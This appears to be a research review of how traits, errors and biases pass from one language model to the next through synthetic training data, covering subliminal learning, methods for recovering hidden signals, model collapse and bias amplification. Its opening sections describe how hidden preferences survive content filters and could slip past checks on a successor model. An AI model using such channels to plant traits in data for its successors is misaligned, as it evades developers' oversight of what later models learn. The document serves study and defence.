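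In one case, data from a teacher that favoured emerald raised the score for green more than the score for emerald. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of 900 such tests. The teacher's own trait still did better than chance, since the figure would be 97% if all 30 traits were equally likely to gain the most. A comparison of groups of related traits, such as colours of similar hue, gives better evidence that related traits are passed on. In all 30 combinations of model, data and training method, preferences gained more on average from teachers in their own group than from teachers in other groups, after an adjustment for general trends. A developer who checks a successor only for its predecessor's exact quirk could therefore miss a related one.

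Researchers can sometimes put the hidden signal into words. On average, no system prompt predicts the teacher's text better than the one that produced it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use this fact to search for that prompt without changing the model's weights. Their method, SALVE, first learns a string of 128 artificial tokens that makes the dataset as predictable as possible when used in place of a system prompt. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in plain words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The recovered prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 trials, while most other methods never did.

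SALVE also worked on some datasets that hadn't changed the student's preference. In some of those cases, small changes to the training, such as adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, produced the preference. A dataset that seems harmless with one model and training method may therefore have an effect with another.

SALVE works best when a single prompt produced the data and the searcher has the model that wrote it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) studied filtered prose instead of numbers, and also found that knowing the generator helps. Its method uses numerical representations of text to compare the average meaning of a dataset's answers with that of unbiased answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when the model that wrote the answers was known,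 and 0.46 when it wasn't. Pretraining text comes from many prompts and often several generators, so hidden traits would be much harder to identify there with either method.

### From number lists to rewritten web pages

Gisler and colleagues came closest to testing the kind of text developers use in pretraining. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, with and without a system prompt expressing love for a particular animal. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers dropped any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, along with any that contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each.

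Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies, the student's preference for dolphins still rose almost as much, by 18 points.

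Checking that rephrased pages are faithful to the originals would therefore not reliably keep out the generator's traits. But in this experiment the teacher and student were the same model, and the student made ten passes over the data. The student also saw the instruction and the original sentence before each paraphrase, while a model in pretraining usually sees only the rewritten page.

In ordinary prose, some of the signal may be visible in the text. Draganov and colleagues had teacher models with preferences such as Catholicism answer everyday requests, then filtered out every answer that seemed to refer to the preference. Students from other model families still picked it up. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the filtered answers. When they generated the data again and filtered it with a stronger model, students trained at rank 1 named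 Catholicism about half as often. A successor can learn from such hints whatever its starting weights.

A model can pass on a trait by choosing text as well as by writing it. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model reads existing pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps the pairs for which a system prompt about loving owls most increases its preference for the better answer. Training on those pairs can give a student model a preference for owls, although the selecting model wrote none of the text. Developers use such pairs in post-training, so this doesn't show that the filters they use on pretraining pages can also pass on traits.

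### Does a shared starting point matter in practice?

Tang and colleagues tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They used versions of Pythia, an open model with 160 million weights, that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They fine-tuned each pretrained student on numbers generated by a teacher. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

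| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

By chance, usually no more than about 2% of students in the last row would beat every control, so some transfer between independently started models is real. It is usually weak, though one independently started student gained 61 points. In the larger OLMo models, 37% of students that shared neither starting weights nor training corpus with their teacher beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These figures come from trying many training settings, so they don't predict the result of a typical run. Feng and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained two students on a million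 number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student named cats 57% to 80% of the time, while a Llama student did so only a few percent of the time.

A successor that starts pretraining from random weights does not share its predecessor's starting point and has not yet learned any language. In its early steps, almost everything it learns from the predecessor's text is ordinary vocabulary and grammar. Later, it may learn the predecessor's habits of wording, but the theorem does not imply that it will also learn a preference for owls. Some transfer could still occur, because two models that learn from similar human text may end up with similar internal structure. That might explain the weak transfer between independently started models, but no one has shown that it does.

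Midtraining can restore the shared starting point. Suppose a developer turns a base model into an assistant, has the assistant rewrite web pages, and then midtrains the original base model on the rewritten pages. The assistant's weights are the base model's weights plus everything that post-training changed, including any faults it introduced. That change is large, and the developer would use a standard optimiser, so the theorem applies only loosely. But the experiments found the strongest transfer in this arrangement, where both models share a starting point. The amount of text is also unlikely to be an obstacle. The successful full fine-tuning run used 500,000 sequences, or roughly 20 million tokens, while the Olmo 3 midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, although ordinary text in the mix would dilute the signal.

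When the generator comes from another developer, as in many open projects, it and the model being trained have different starting points. The risk is greater when a company uses its own assistant to write midtraining text for the base model that the assistant was built on, or for a later version of that base model.

No published experiment seems to have pretrained a model from scratch on text rewritten by a model with a known hidden trait. A small version would take little compute. Training a model with 160 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than the largest run in Patel and Han's study of data quality, and rewriting that much text at FinePhrase's speed would take about 100 GPU-hours. Researchers could have two copies of a generator, one with the trait and one without, rewrite the same pages, then pretrain a successor on each set from random weights.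 They could also midtrain the generator's own base model on each set. If the trait appeared only after midtraining, the shared starting point would be the likely reason. If it also appeared in the successors trained from random weights, changing the base model wouldn't be enough to stop it.

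## Do models get worse when each learns from the last?

Models do get worse when each one trains only on unselected text from the model before it, an effect known as model collapse. Researchers have shown this for simple statistical models and for language models with up to several billion weights. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents most of the damage. Today's pipelines keep it, and much of their synthetic text starts from a human document, so they are much closer to this case than to training only on model output.

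### Copying a bell curve

Take the heights of 100 people and fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to them. Draw 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, discard the originals, fit a second curve to the artificial heights, and keep going. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, sets the curve's variance (the square of its standard deviation) to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n samples. After t rounds,

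expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 samples, each round loses 1% of the variance, and after 100 rounds only 37% remains. Extreme values become rare fastest. If 1 person in 370 originally had a height at least a certain distance from the average, such heights would now turn up about once in 1.4 million draws.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 100% of the original in every round. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors is usually below 1. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. With 100 samples per round, half of all runs would have about 36% or less of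 the original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average at 100%.

In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves similar results and concludes that collapse occurs unless old data stays in the sample or the samples grow fast enough. If the sample doubled every round, the expected variance under maximum likelihood would never fall below about 98% of its original value.

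Language models train on trillions of tokens, so this kind of shrinkage would take an enormous number of generations. Rare content is easier to lose, because its survival depends on how often each item appears. Suppose one page in a million mentions a particular village festival. A model that reproduces these proportions perfectly and writes a million pages has a 37% chance of never mentioning the festival. With ten million pages, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. If the festival is left out and no human text remains in the training data, the next model can't learn about it.

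### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data, so that later models represent the original data less and less accurately. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

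They trace this to three kinds of error. The first comes from finite samples, which cause the losses described above and would not matter with unlimited data. The second comes from models that can't represent the data. A single bell curve can't represent a mixture of two groups with different average heights, however many people one measures. On its own, this error happens only once, because the second generation learns from data drawn from a single curve, which it can fit perfectly. The third comes from imperfect training, since a model that could represent the data exactly may still fail to learn to do so.

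These errors can interact. A more flexible model can represent the data better, but it can also copy the random quirks of a particular sample more closely and pass them on to the next model.

### Nine generations of a small language model

For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then fine-tuned the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the experiment five times. Each generation started from the model that had done best on the real articles, which probably made the collapse milder.

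The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles. In later generations that saw no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Even a 28-point rise, to 62, would leave perplexity far below 115, so these models had still learned a good deal about Wikipedia from generated text.

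In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. This version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

The printed samples are more striking than the averages. Given a passage on medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with church architecture, though with muddled dates. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers penalised repetition to rule it out as the cause of the decline, perplexity doubled.

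Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Their output became narrower and gained new errors.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

Developers usually keep their old training data when they get new text, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens when each generation's data replaces the earlier data and when it is added to it. The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation fits the weights to its data, then uses them to produce new outputs, with random noise added, for the next generation to train on.

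If E is the first generation's error, the error after n generations is

replacing: E × n

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E

This happens because the newest data makes up a shrinking share of the total. By generation 10, it is a tenth of the dataset, so its random noise shifts the fitted weights by only a tenth as much. Error grows with the square of the shift, so the noise adds a hundredth as much error. These contributions shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

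Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which developers discard all older data but generate a larger dataset each time. The contributions are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

| Generations | Replacing | Only new synthetic data, in growing amounts | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
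| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The entries are multiples of the first generation's error. Accumulating data keeps the error bounded even though the human-written share of the data falls to 1% by generation 100. The error never drops below that of the first generation, because all the later data comes from models that inherited the first model's mistakes, and this setup adds no new human data that could correct them.

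How fast models get worse depends on the mathematical setup. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive that errors grow exponentially when there isn't enough real data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. After each generation, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size. Replacing the old data with the new raised the loss on unseen stories for every model and sampling setting they tried, while adding the new data to the old kept the loss level or lowered it. In the eighth generation of replacement, a 125-million-weight model was writing nonsense words.

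Accumulation also gave later models more data and therefore more training steps. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained some models on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra training didn't fully explain the result.

The experiment is limited by its "real" data, TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote and which is much less varied than human writing. The tests show what happens when a chain of models keeps its original data, but not how well the chain would preserve unusual human writing from the web. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated images.

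### What if new human data keeps arriving?

Each new crawl contains a mixture of human- and model-written pages, but the accumulation theory assumes that people contribute data only once. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives such a mixture every round and can't tell which examples are synthetic.

In their simplest case, the learner estimates an average. The first batch is entirely human. In later batches, a share α of the examples centres on the learner's previous estimate, and the rest centre on the true value. The learner averages everything it has seen. Their exact formula gives these errors after ten rounds:

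| Synthetic share of each new batch | Error compared with the first round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 112% |
| 100% | 155% |

The last row matches the accumulation result in the previous table. When the model-written share α is below one half, the error after t rounds eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with human data alone, though from a higher level. Above one half, it falls in proportion to 1/t^(2(1 − α)), so at 90%, halving the error would eventually take 32 times as many rounds.

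In classification, the change is sharper when the model's share of new labels passes one half. Suppose the true cut-off between two categories is 50, but the first model puts it at 60. It mislabels everything between 50 and 60. If more than half of the new labels come from that model, most labels in this range are wrong, and the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on the training data stays near 60. Amin and colleagues prove that the error can stop falling in this way when the learner always picks the model that best fits its training data, a method called empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary pretraining, which lowers the average loss, is a version of this method.

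The paper also proves that other algorithms can keep improving at any synthetic share below 100%. These algorithms use the earlier models as well as the data, and the proof does not account for how much computation they would need. Collapse above a 50% synthetic share is therefore a weakness of the learning method, since the data still contains the right answer.

In this theory, synthetic data never helps. After ten rounds, a learner that could recognise and discard the synthetic 40% would have about 16% of the first round's error, compared with 25% if it kept everything. Yet in experiments, training on rephrased pages has improved models. The results differ because the theory's synthetic examples only repeat a previous estimate, whereas a good rewrite draws on a human document and can make its content easier to learn.

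### Can a tiny synthetic share stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a bleaker conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They find that even when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop helping. In principle, the same applies to 0.1%, or any other share that stays fixed as the dataset grows.

Their simplest result also concerns linear regression. For a model with d weights and n training examples, of which a fraction p is synthetic, the error on real data is approximately

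error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the outputs, and c² measures how far the synthetic source's rule departs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so adding data cannot bring the error below p²c². Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers this limit but removes it only if their weight falls to zero.

When the synthetic share is small, the floor is extremely low and can be too low for anyone to notice. If σ² and c² are both 1, the two terms are equal at about 6 examples per weight with 40% synthetic data, 10,000 with 1%, and a million with 0.1%. Training tokens aren't directly comparable to regression examples, but even Laguna XS.2 was trained on only about 10,000 tokens per active weight.

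The result also depends on assumptions that fit language models poorly. It assumes that nobody filters or corrects the data, and that the synthetic source has a systematic error that never shrinks, although a better generator would have a smaller error. It also assumes that inputs from the two sources look the same, so the model has to compromise between their rules. A language model can often tell generated text from human text by its context, so it doesn't have to compromise as much.

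Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that follows a different distribution from the test data. By that definition, human forum posts would be synthetic for a model tested on encyclopaedia articles, and mixing them in would create a floor too. The theorem therefore applies to mismatched data in general and doesn't show that text is harmful just because a model wrote it.

Their language-model test offers some support. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on simple stories, had it write more, and trained new models on mixtures of the original and generated stories. Even a moderate share of generated stories made the models improve more slowly as the training data grew. The researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually, but they didn't train long enough to see it. In a test with generated stories alone, larger models, with up to 204 million weights,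 did better than smaller ones at first but worse after about 30 billion tokens, so a bigger model may not solve the problem.

### One name for several problems

Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that accumulating data avoids collapse because the error stays bounded. But in their regression example, the error also stops falling however much data one adds, which Dohmatob and colleagues call strong collapse. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same error curve shows collapse.

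Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. They found eight definitions in use, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, a 2026 study by Guo, Wu and Yiu. They argue that researchers should state their definition and report which kinds of deterioration they observed, instead of asking whether collapse happened. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so he has a stake in the dispute, but others agree that the term is unclear. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition.

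*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes judging what happens in a single chain of models instead of the average over many chains. In the bell curve example with the unbiased formula, the average variance never falls, but the variance in almost every individual chain goes to zero. A few chains with high variance keep the average from falling, and a developer who builds only one chain can't count on getting one of those.

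Confusion over definitions can also make the evidence sound worse than it is. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is inevitable without real data, that a small share of synthetic data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The first claim comes from results on closed loops, and the second from theory about a fixed source of synthetic data that doesn't match the real data. Together, these two claims suggest that models trained on a corpus with 1% synthetic text will eventually produce gibberish, but neither result shows this.

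### Are the experiments too crude?

Pierre-Carl Langlais, of the French AI company Pleias, objects that collapse studies test crude ways of generating text. He has a good case, because Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which tracks a few likely continuations and picks the most probable overall. This removes rare phrasing directly, before sampling error can.

A lower sampling temperature has a similar effect. Setting the temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and one has a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the model picks that word about 0.14% of the time. If the next model learns that rate perfectly and generates at the same temperature, it picks the word less than 0.01% of the time. This loss doesn't require a small sample, a limited model or bad training. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement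 chains, the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

Some reported collapse may come from a software setting. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A number called a seed determines the random draws the program uses to choose tokens. If a researcher gives one seed to a whole batch, every request gets the same draws, so the program picks certain words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes those words more likely, and reusing the seed in the next generation favours them again.

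Liu and Han fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages. When they used the same random seed throughout, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The share stayed at about 0.95 when they changed the shared seed each generation, and above 0.99 when they gave each request its own seed. They also found signs of seed reuse in data from a published study of model collapse that used a model with 27 billion weights.

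Without the reused seed, five of the eight models still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations, though their word sequences stayed varied. A reused seed also can't explain the results of the original Wikipedia experiment, which used beam search, a method that involves no random draws.

Better prompts and filters don't guarantee success either. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) describes further pretraining OLMo-2 models on their own text over several rounds, with different prompts and filters. Neither perplexity nor benchmark performance improved at any model size. The paper attributes successful self-training elsewhere to people designing the generation process and bringing in outside knowledge. That explanation supports Langlais's distinction between crude and careful generation, but the experiment shows only that the simpler methods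 failed.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares training on model output with the way people pass on language. In experiments where each person learns an artificial language from the previous learner, the language tends to become simpler and more regular. It stays expressive only if people also have to use it to communicate.

Guo and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations of self-training with 50,000 passages each, fine-tuning the original base model each time. They scored whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures, as "Anna sent Tom a letter" and "The bank sent Priya a bill" do. On natural text, the score rose to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. A researcher who stopped after three generations could have concluded that self-training made the language better organised.

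The score held only when a larger model chose the best 70% of passages. Keeping a random 70% didn't sustain it, so the benefit came from the selection, not from having fewer passages. The larger model judged passages partly by testing whether a reader could answer questions from them, which gave the loop a source of judgement other than the generator. But selection can also do harm, and *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites work in which selecting biased data sped up collapse.

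Changing the training loss is another way to slow the decline. *ForTIFAI* (2025) starts from the observation that models are more confident about text they generated themselves than about unseen data. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence:

loss on a token = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

Here p is the probability of the correct token and γ is a threshold the developer chooses. If γ is 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.97 has no effect on training, so more of the learning comes from less predictable text. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, models trained this way tolerate 2.3 times more synthetic data before they collapse.

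The work has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, judging by Parker's description in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026). Parker notes that the method delays collapse but doesn't eliminate it.

### Which case do today's pipelines resemble?

Current pretraining most resembles accumulation with new human data. Among developers that publish figures, synthetic text makes up at most about 40% of the whole run, and the rest is mostly human text that they keep from one model to the next. None of them trains a flagship model only on the previous model's unprompted output, as happens in the replacement experiments. Developers also filter their data and often use several generators, whose random errors are less likely to coincide.

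The text that each generation rewrites makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a generator corrupts 1% of the facts each time it rewrites a page. After ten generations that each rewrite the previous version, about 90% of the facts will survive, compared with 99% if each generation rewrites the original human page. Most large rephrasing projects work from web pages, so their errors don't build up in the same way.

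There are exceptions. NVIDIA translated some text that another model may already have rewritten, and EngGPT2's midtraining relied on datasets that earlier models had helped to write. Solar Open's midtraining mix is also well over half reasoning data. But these chains are only a few steps long and use outside generators, and the models also trained on ordinary pretraining text, so they differ from the closed loops in which researchers have seen severe collapse.

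A 40% share isn't far below the one-half threshold in Amin and colleagues' theory, and undetected chatbot text on the web could bring the share closer. The comparison is loose, though, because their threshold applies to examples that contain only the previous model's estimate. A model's rewrite of a human-written page also contains what the human author knew, so it should do less damage than its token count suggests.

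The synthetic share can also be much higher on particular subjects than in the corpus as a whole. Old web pages preserve what people wrote about the Roman Empire, but they contain nothing about a programming library released this year. If chatbots write most of the tutorials for that library, well over half of the data on it could be synthetic, even in a mostly human corpus. A mistake in the first few tutorials could then become the most common answer, with no older human text to correct it.

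## Which mistakes and biases pass from predecessor to successor?

Factual errors, stereotypes and political leanings can all pass from one model to the next. In most experiments they persist, fade, or grow for a round or two and then level off. The clearest cases of steady growth come from models that continue training from the previous model's weights, whereas pretraining starts from random weights. Flaws in values may be harder to contain than factual errors, because there is no answer key to check values against and people have written relatively little about how an AI system should behave.

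### Errors in rewritten and composed text

In at least one medical test, models left out far more facts than they invented. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compares rewritten clinical notes with the originals, fact by fact. When a Llama model did the rewriting, 90.3% of the claims in the new notes were correct, but the notes kept only 58.7% of the original facts. A Mistral model did better, with 97.2% of claims correct and 81.2% of facts kept. That works out to about seven wrong claims per note for Llama and three for Mistral.

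When models rewrote clinical notes, the longest notes lost the most facts. In notes above 2,000 words, as few as 30% of the facts survived. Rewriting a note in chunks preserved more detail but also produced more false claims. The most common mistake was misreading the clinical context. The models also confused blood pressure values with breathing rates and made up names and dates, although the real notes no longer contained any. Clinical shorthand is unusually hard to read, so models would probably rewrite ordinary web pages more faithfully.

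Generators that compose new documents have more chances to introduce errors. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), in which a model learns to write one document from a related one, reports factual errors in 15.1% of generated documents at a scale of 200 billion tokens and in 8.7% at a trillion. About a third of the documents contained no factual claims. Real documents had fewer errors, though the error rate at the larger scale was close to theirs. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which gives the same figures, reports that a language model judged the documents. That model may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

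These rates look worse than the Mistral figure partly because they are per document rather than per claim. A document with 20 claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has about a 15% chance of containing at least one error.

An error in the training text doesn't always reach the successor's answers. If nine pages give the right year for a battle and one rewrite gives a wrong one, a model that picks the most likely answer will still give the right year. But if the rewrite is the only page about the battle, the model has nothing else to learn from. Rewriting a page several times helps against random slips, which differ between rewrites, but not against a misunderstanding the generator repeats every time. No published study seems to have traced individual errors from a generator's text into a successor's answers, so the fraction that get through is unknown.

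### A small model of error growth

A simple equation can show when such errors would build up. It is an illustration, not a published result:

e(next) = (1 − a) × h + a × (g × e + n)

Here e is the share of claims that the current model gets wrong, and e(next) is the same figure for its successor. a is the synthetic share of the training data, and h is the error rate of human text. The generator passes on a fraction g of its own errors and adds new ones at a rate n. The table assumes that h is 2%, n is 1% and g is 0.9, and that the first model learned only from human text.

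| Synthetic share | First successor | Fifth successor | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The final level is ((1 − a)h + an) / (1 − ag). Errors grow without limit only if a × g reaches 1, though a real error rate would stop at 100%. Reaching 1 requires either that all the text is synthetic and no error is ever corrected, or that errors multiply, for example because one false belief leads a generator to write several false claims.

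Synthetic text raises the error rate only if the generator adds more errors than it corrects. In the table, the generator starts with a 2% error rate, corrects a tenth of those errors (0.2 percentage points), and adds 1 percentage point of new ones. If it corrected half of the original errors instead, it would remove as many as it added, and the error rate would stay at 2% whatever the share of synthetic text.

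The equation applies when the generator writes from its own knowledge, as it does when it writes a textbook. If every generation instead rewrites the original human-written pages, the error rate stays at the first successor's level, 2.3% or 2.6%.

The equation also assumes a successor is exactly as accurate as its training text, but a model may learn to ignore scattered mistakes or overgeneralise from a few. It uses one synthetic share for every subject, so it understates the problem in subjects where models write most of the text. And it keeps n fixed, although developers often change their generators and filters.

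### Gender and political bias over several generations

Whether a bias grows depends partly on how a model chooses its output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse" and the pictures don't show which label is correct. A model that always picks the likelier label will label everyone in the next batch a nurse, and if that batch is as large as the first, 83% of the labels in the combined dataset will be "nurse". A model that draws labels at random, in the proportions it learned, will keep the figure at 67%.

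Text generators often sample at a temperature between 0, which always picks the most likely option, and 1, which keeps the proportions the model learned. At a temperature of 0.7, a two-thirds majority between two options becomes 73% of the output. If the next model trains only on that output and generates at the same temperature, the majority grows to 80%.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit. Suppose each round adds m human examples and k model-written ones, and a trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. The total increase in bias can then never exceed

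δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 1.67δ with 40% synthetic data and 5δ with 80%, so it is not very useful when δ is large. In experiments, gender bias grew quickly in a system that labelled people's roles in pictures. Toxicity and repetition grew in generated text, much more with beam search than with random sampling.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a language model on biographies it had written. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, about 2 million tokens. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones or from a prompt containing three real examples.

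As a control, one model kept training on the human biographies. In the "iterative regeneration" regime, a fresh copy of the starting model trained on each round's new text. In "recursive contamination", each model continued training from the previous one's weights, so both the text and the weights carried over.

In the main test, the model reads a real biography and chooses between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men, then took the root mean square of these differences as the overall gap. They also tracked general knowledge with MMLU. After the initial training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and the MMLU score was 42.1%.

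| Training regime | Range of the gap | Final gap | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 11.3–13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Regeneration, continued biographies | 14.2–18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Regeneration, prompted biographies | 16.4–19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Recursive, continued biographies | 15.4–20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Recursive, prompted biographies | 13.5–18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Only synthetic text widened the gap, and it did so in all four versions. But much of the increase came in the first round. In the first regeneration row, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 and then moved up and down without a clear trend. In the last row, the gap ends almost where it began, but by then the model was scoring at chance on MMLU and had become worse at recognising professions, and guessing narrows the gap because it treats men and women alike.

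Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since the fairness gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points while MMLU fell by at most 1.6. Perplexity also improved in every version, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's own training text, which gets easier to predict as it gets more uniform. MMLU also fell with human biographies, so the fall isn't specific to synthetic text. Results for single professions were very noisy. In one version, the gap for nurses went from 8 points to 49 and then to 12 in successive rounds.

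Political bias has grown in similar experiments. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B continue news articles and counted the right-leaning continuations with a classifier. They also reduced the share of left-leaning prompts each round, to imitate users who leave because a model serves them badly. A control had the same changing mix but used real articles.

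When each model continued from the last, the right-leaning share rose from 56% to 71% in three rounds, while it reached 60% in the control. So about three-quarters of the rise came from the synthetic text and the rest from the changing mix. When each round restarted from the base model, the share reached 65% and had almost stopped rising by the third round. Although three-fifths of the original articles leaned left, the first model already scored 56% right-leaning, so the base model or the classifier may have been biased to the right.

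The same study found that performance gaps between groups, here easy and hard mathematics questions, tended to shrink. Keeping old data slowed this change and also helped preserve mathematical ability, which suggests that the gaps shrank partly because the model was getting worse overall.

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, an old and small model, grew steadily more right-leaning, and argues that bias can grow even without the sampling errors that drive model collapse. The first version, from 2024, reported that two remedies, including keeping earlier data, worked against both bias and collapse. The published version reports that bias kept growing even when the remedies controlled collapse. A developer who prevents collapse by keeping earlier data may therefore not have controlled bias.

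### Experiments that mostly found no amplification

The broadest study so far, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. They then trained each generation from the same initial model, using text written by the generation before. A second model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later counted as amplification.

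In the version closest to pretraining, where base models wrote free-form documents and trained on them, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The results with chat responses were just as fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when 24 examples had established the trait, but almost disappeared with 26. Ten repeats of one successful run with new random seeds all failed to reproduce the growth. With larger samples, traits mostly stayed at their original strength, in one test for at least 20 rounds.

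When a trait did grow stronger, the text usually became incoherent. The most optimistic model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis. A developer would notice such text long before using it for pretraining.

Preference training was the exception. The researchers repeatedly trained a model to prefer the latest version's answers to the initial model's, each time continuing from the latest weights. Traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed coherent. Restarting from the initial model each round mostly removed the effect. Continued preference training pushes the model further from its starting point every round, whereas ordinary training on text only trains it to imitate its predecessor, usually imperfectly.

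All of these runs were tiny, with at most about a thousand examples per round and 12 test questions per trait. They don't rule out slow growth in a pretraining run with trillions of tokens.

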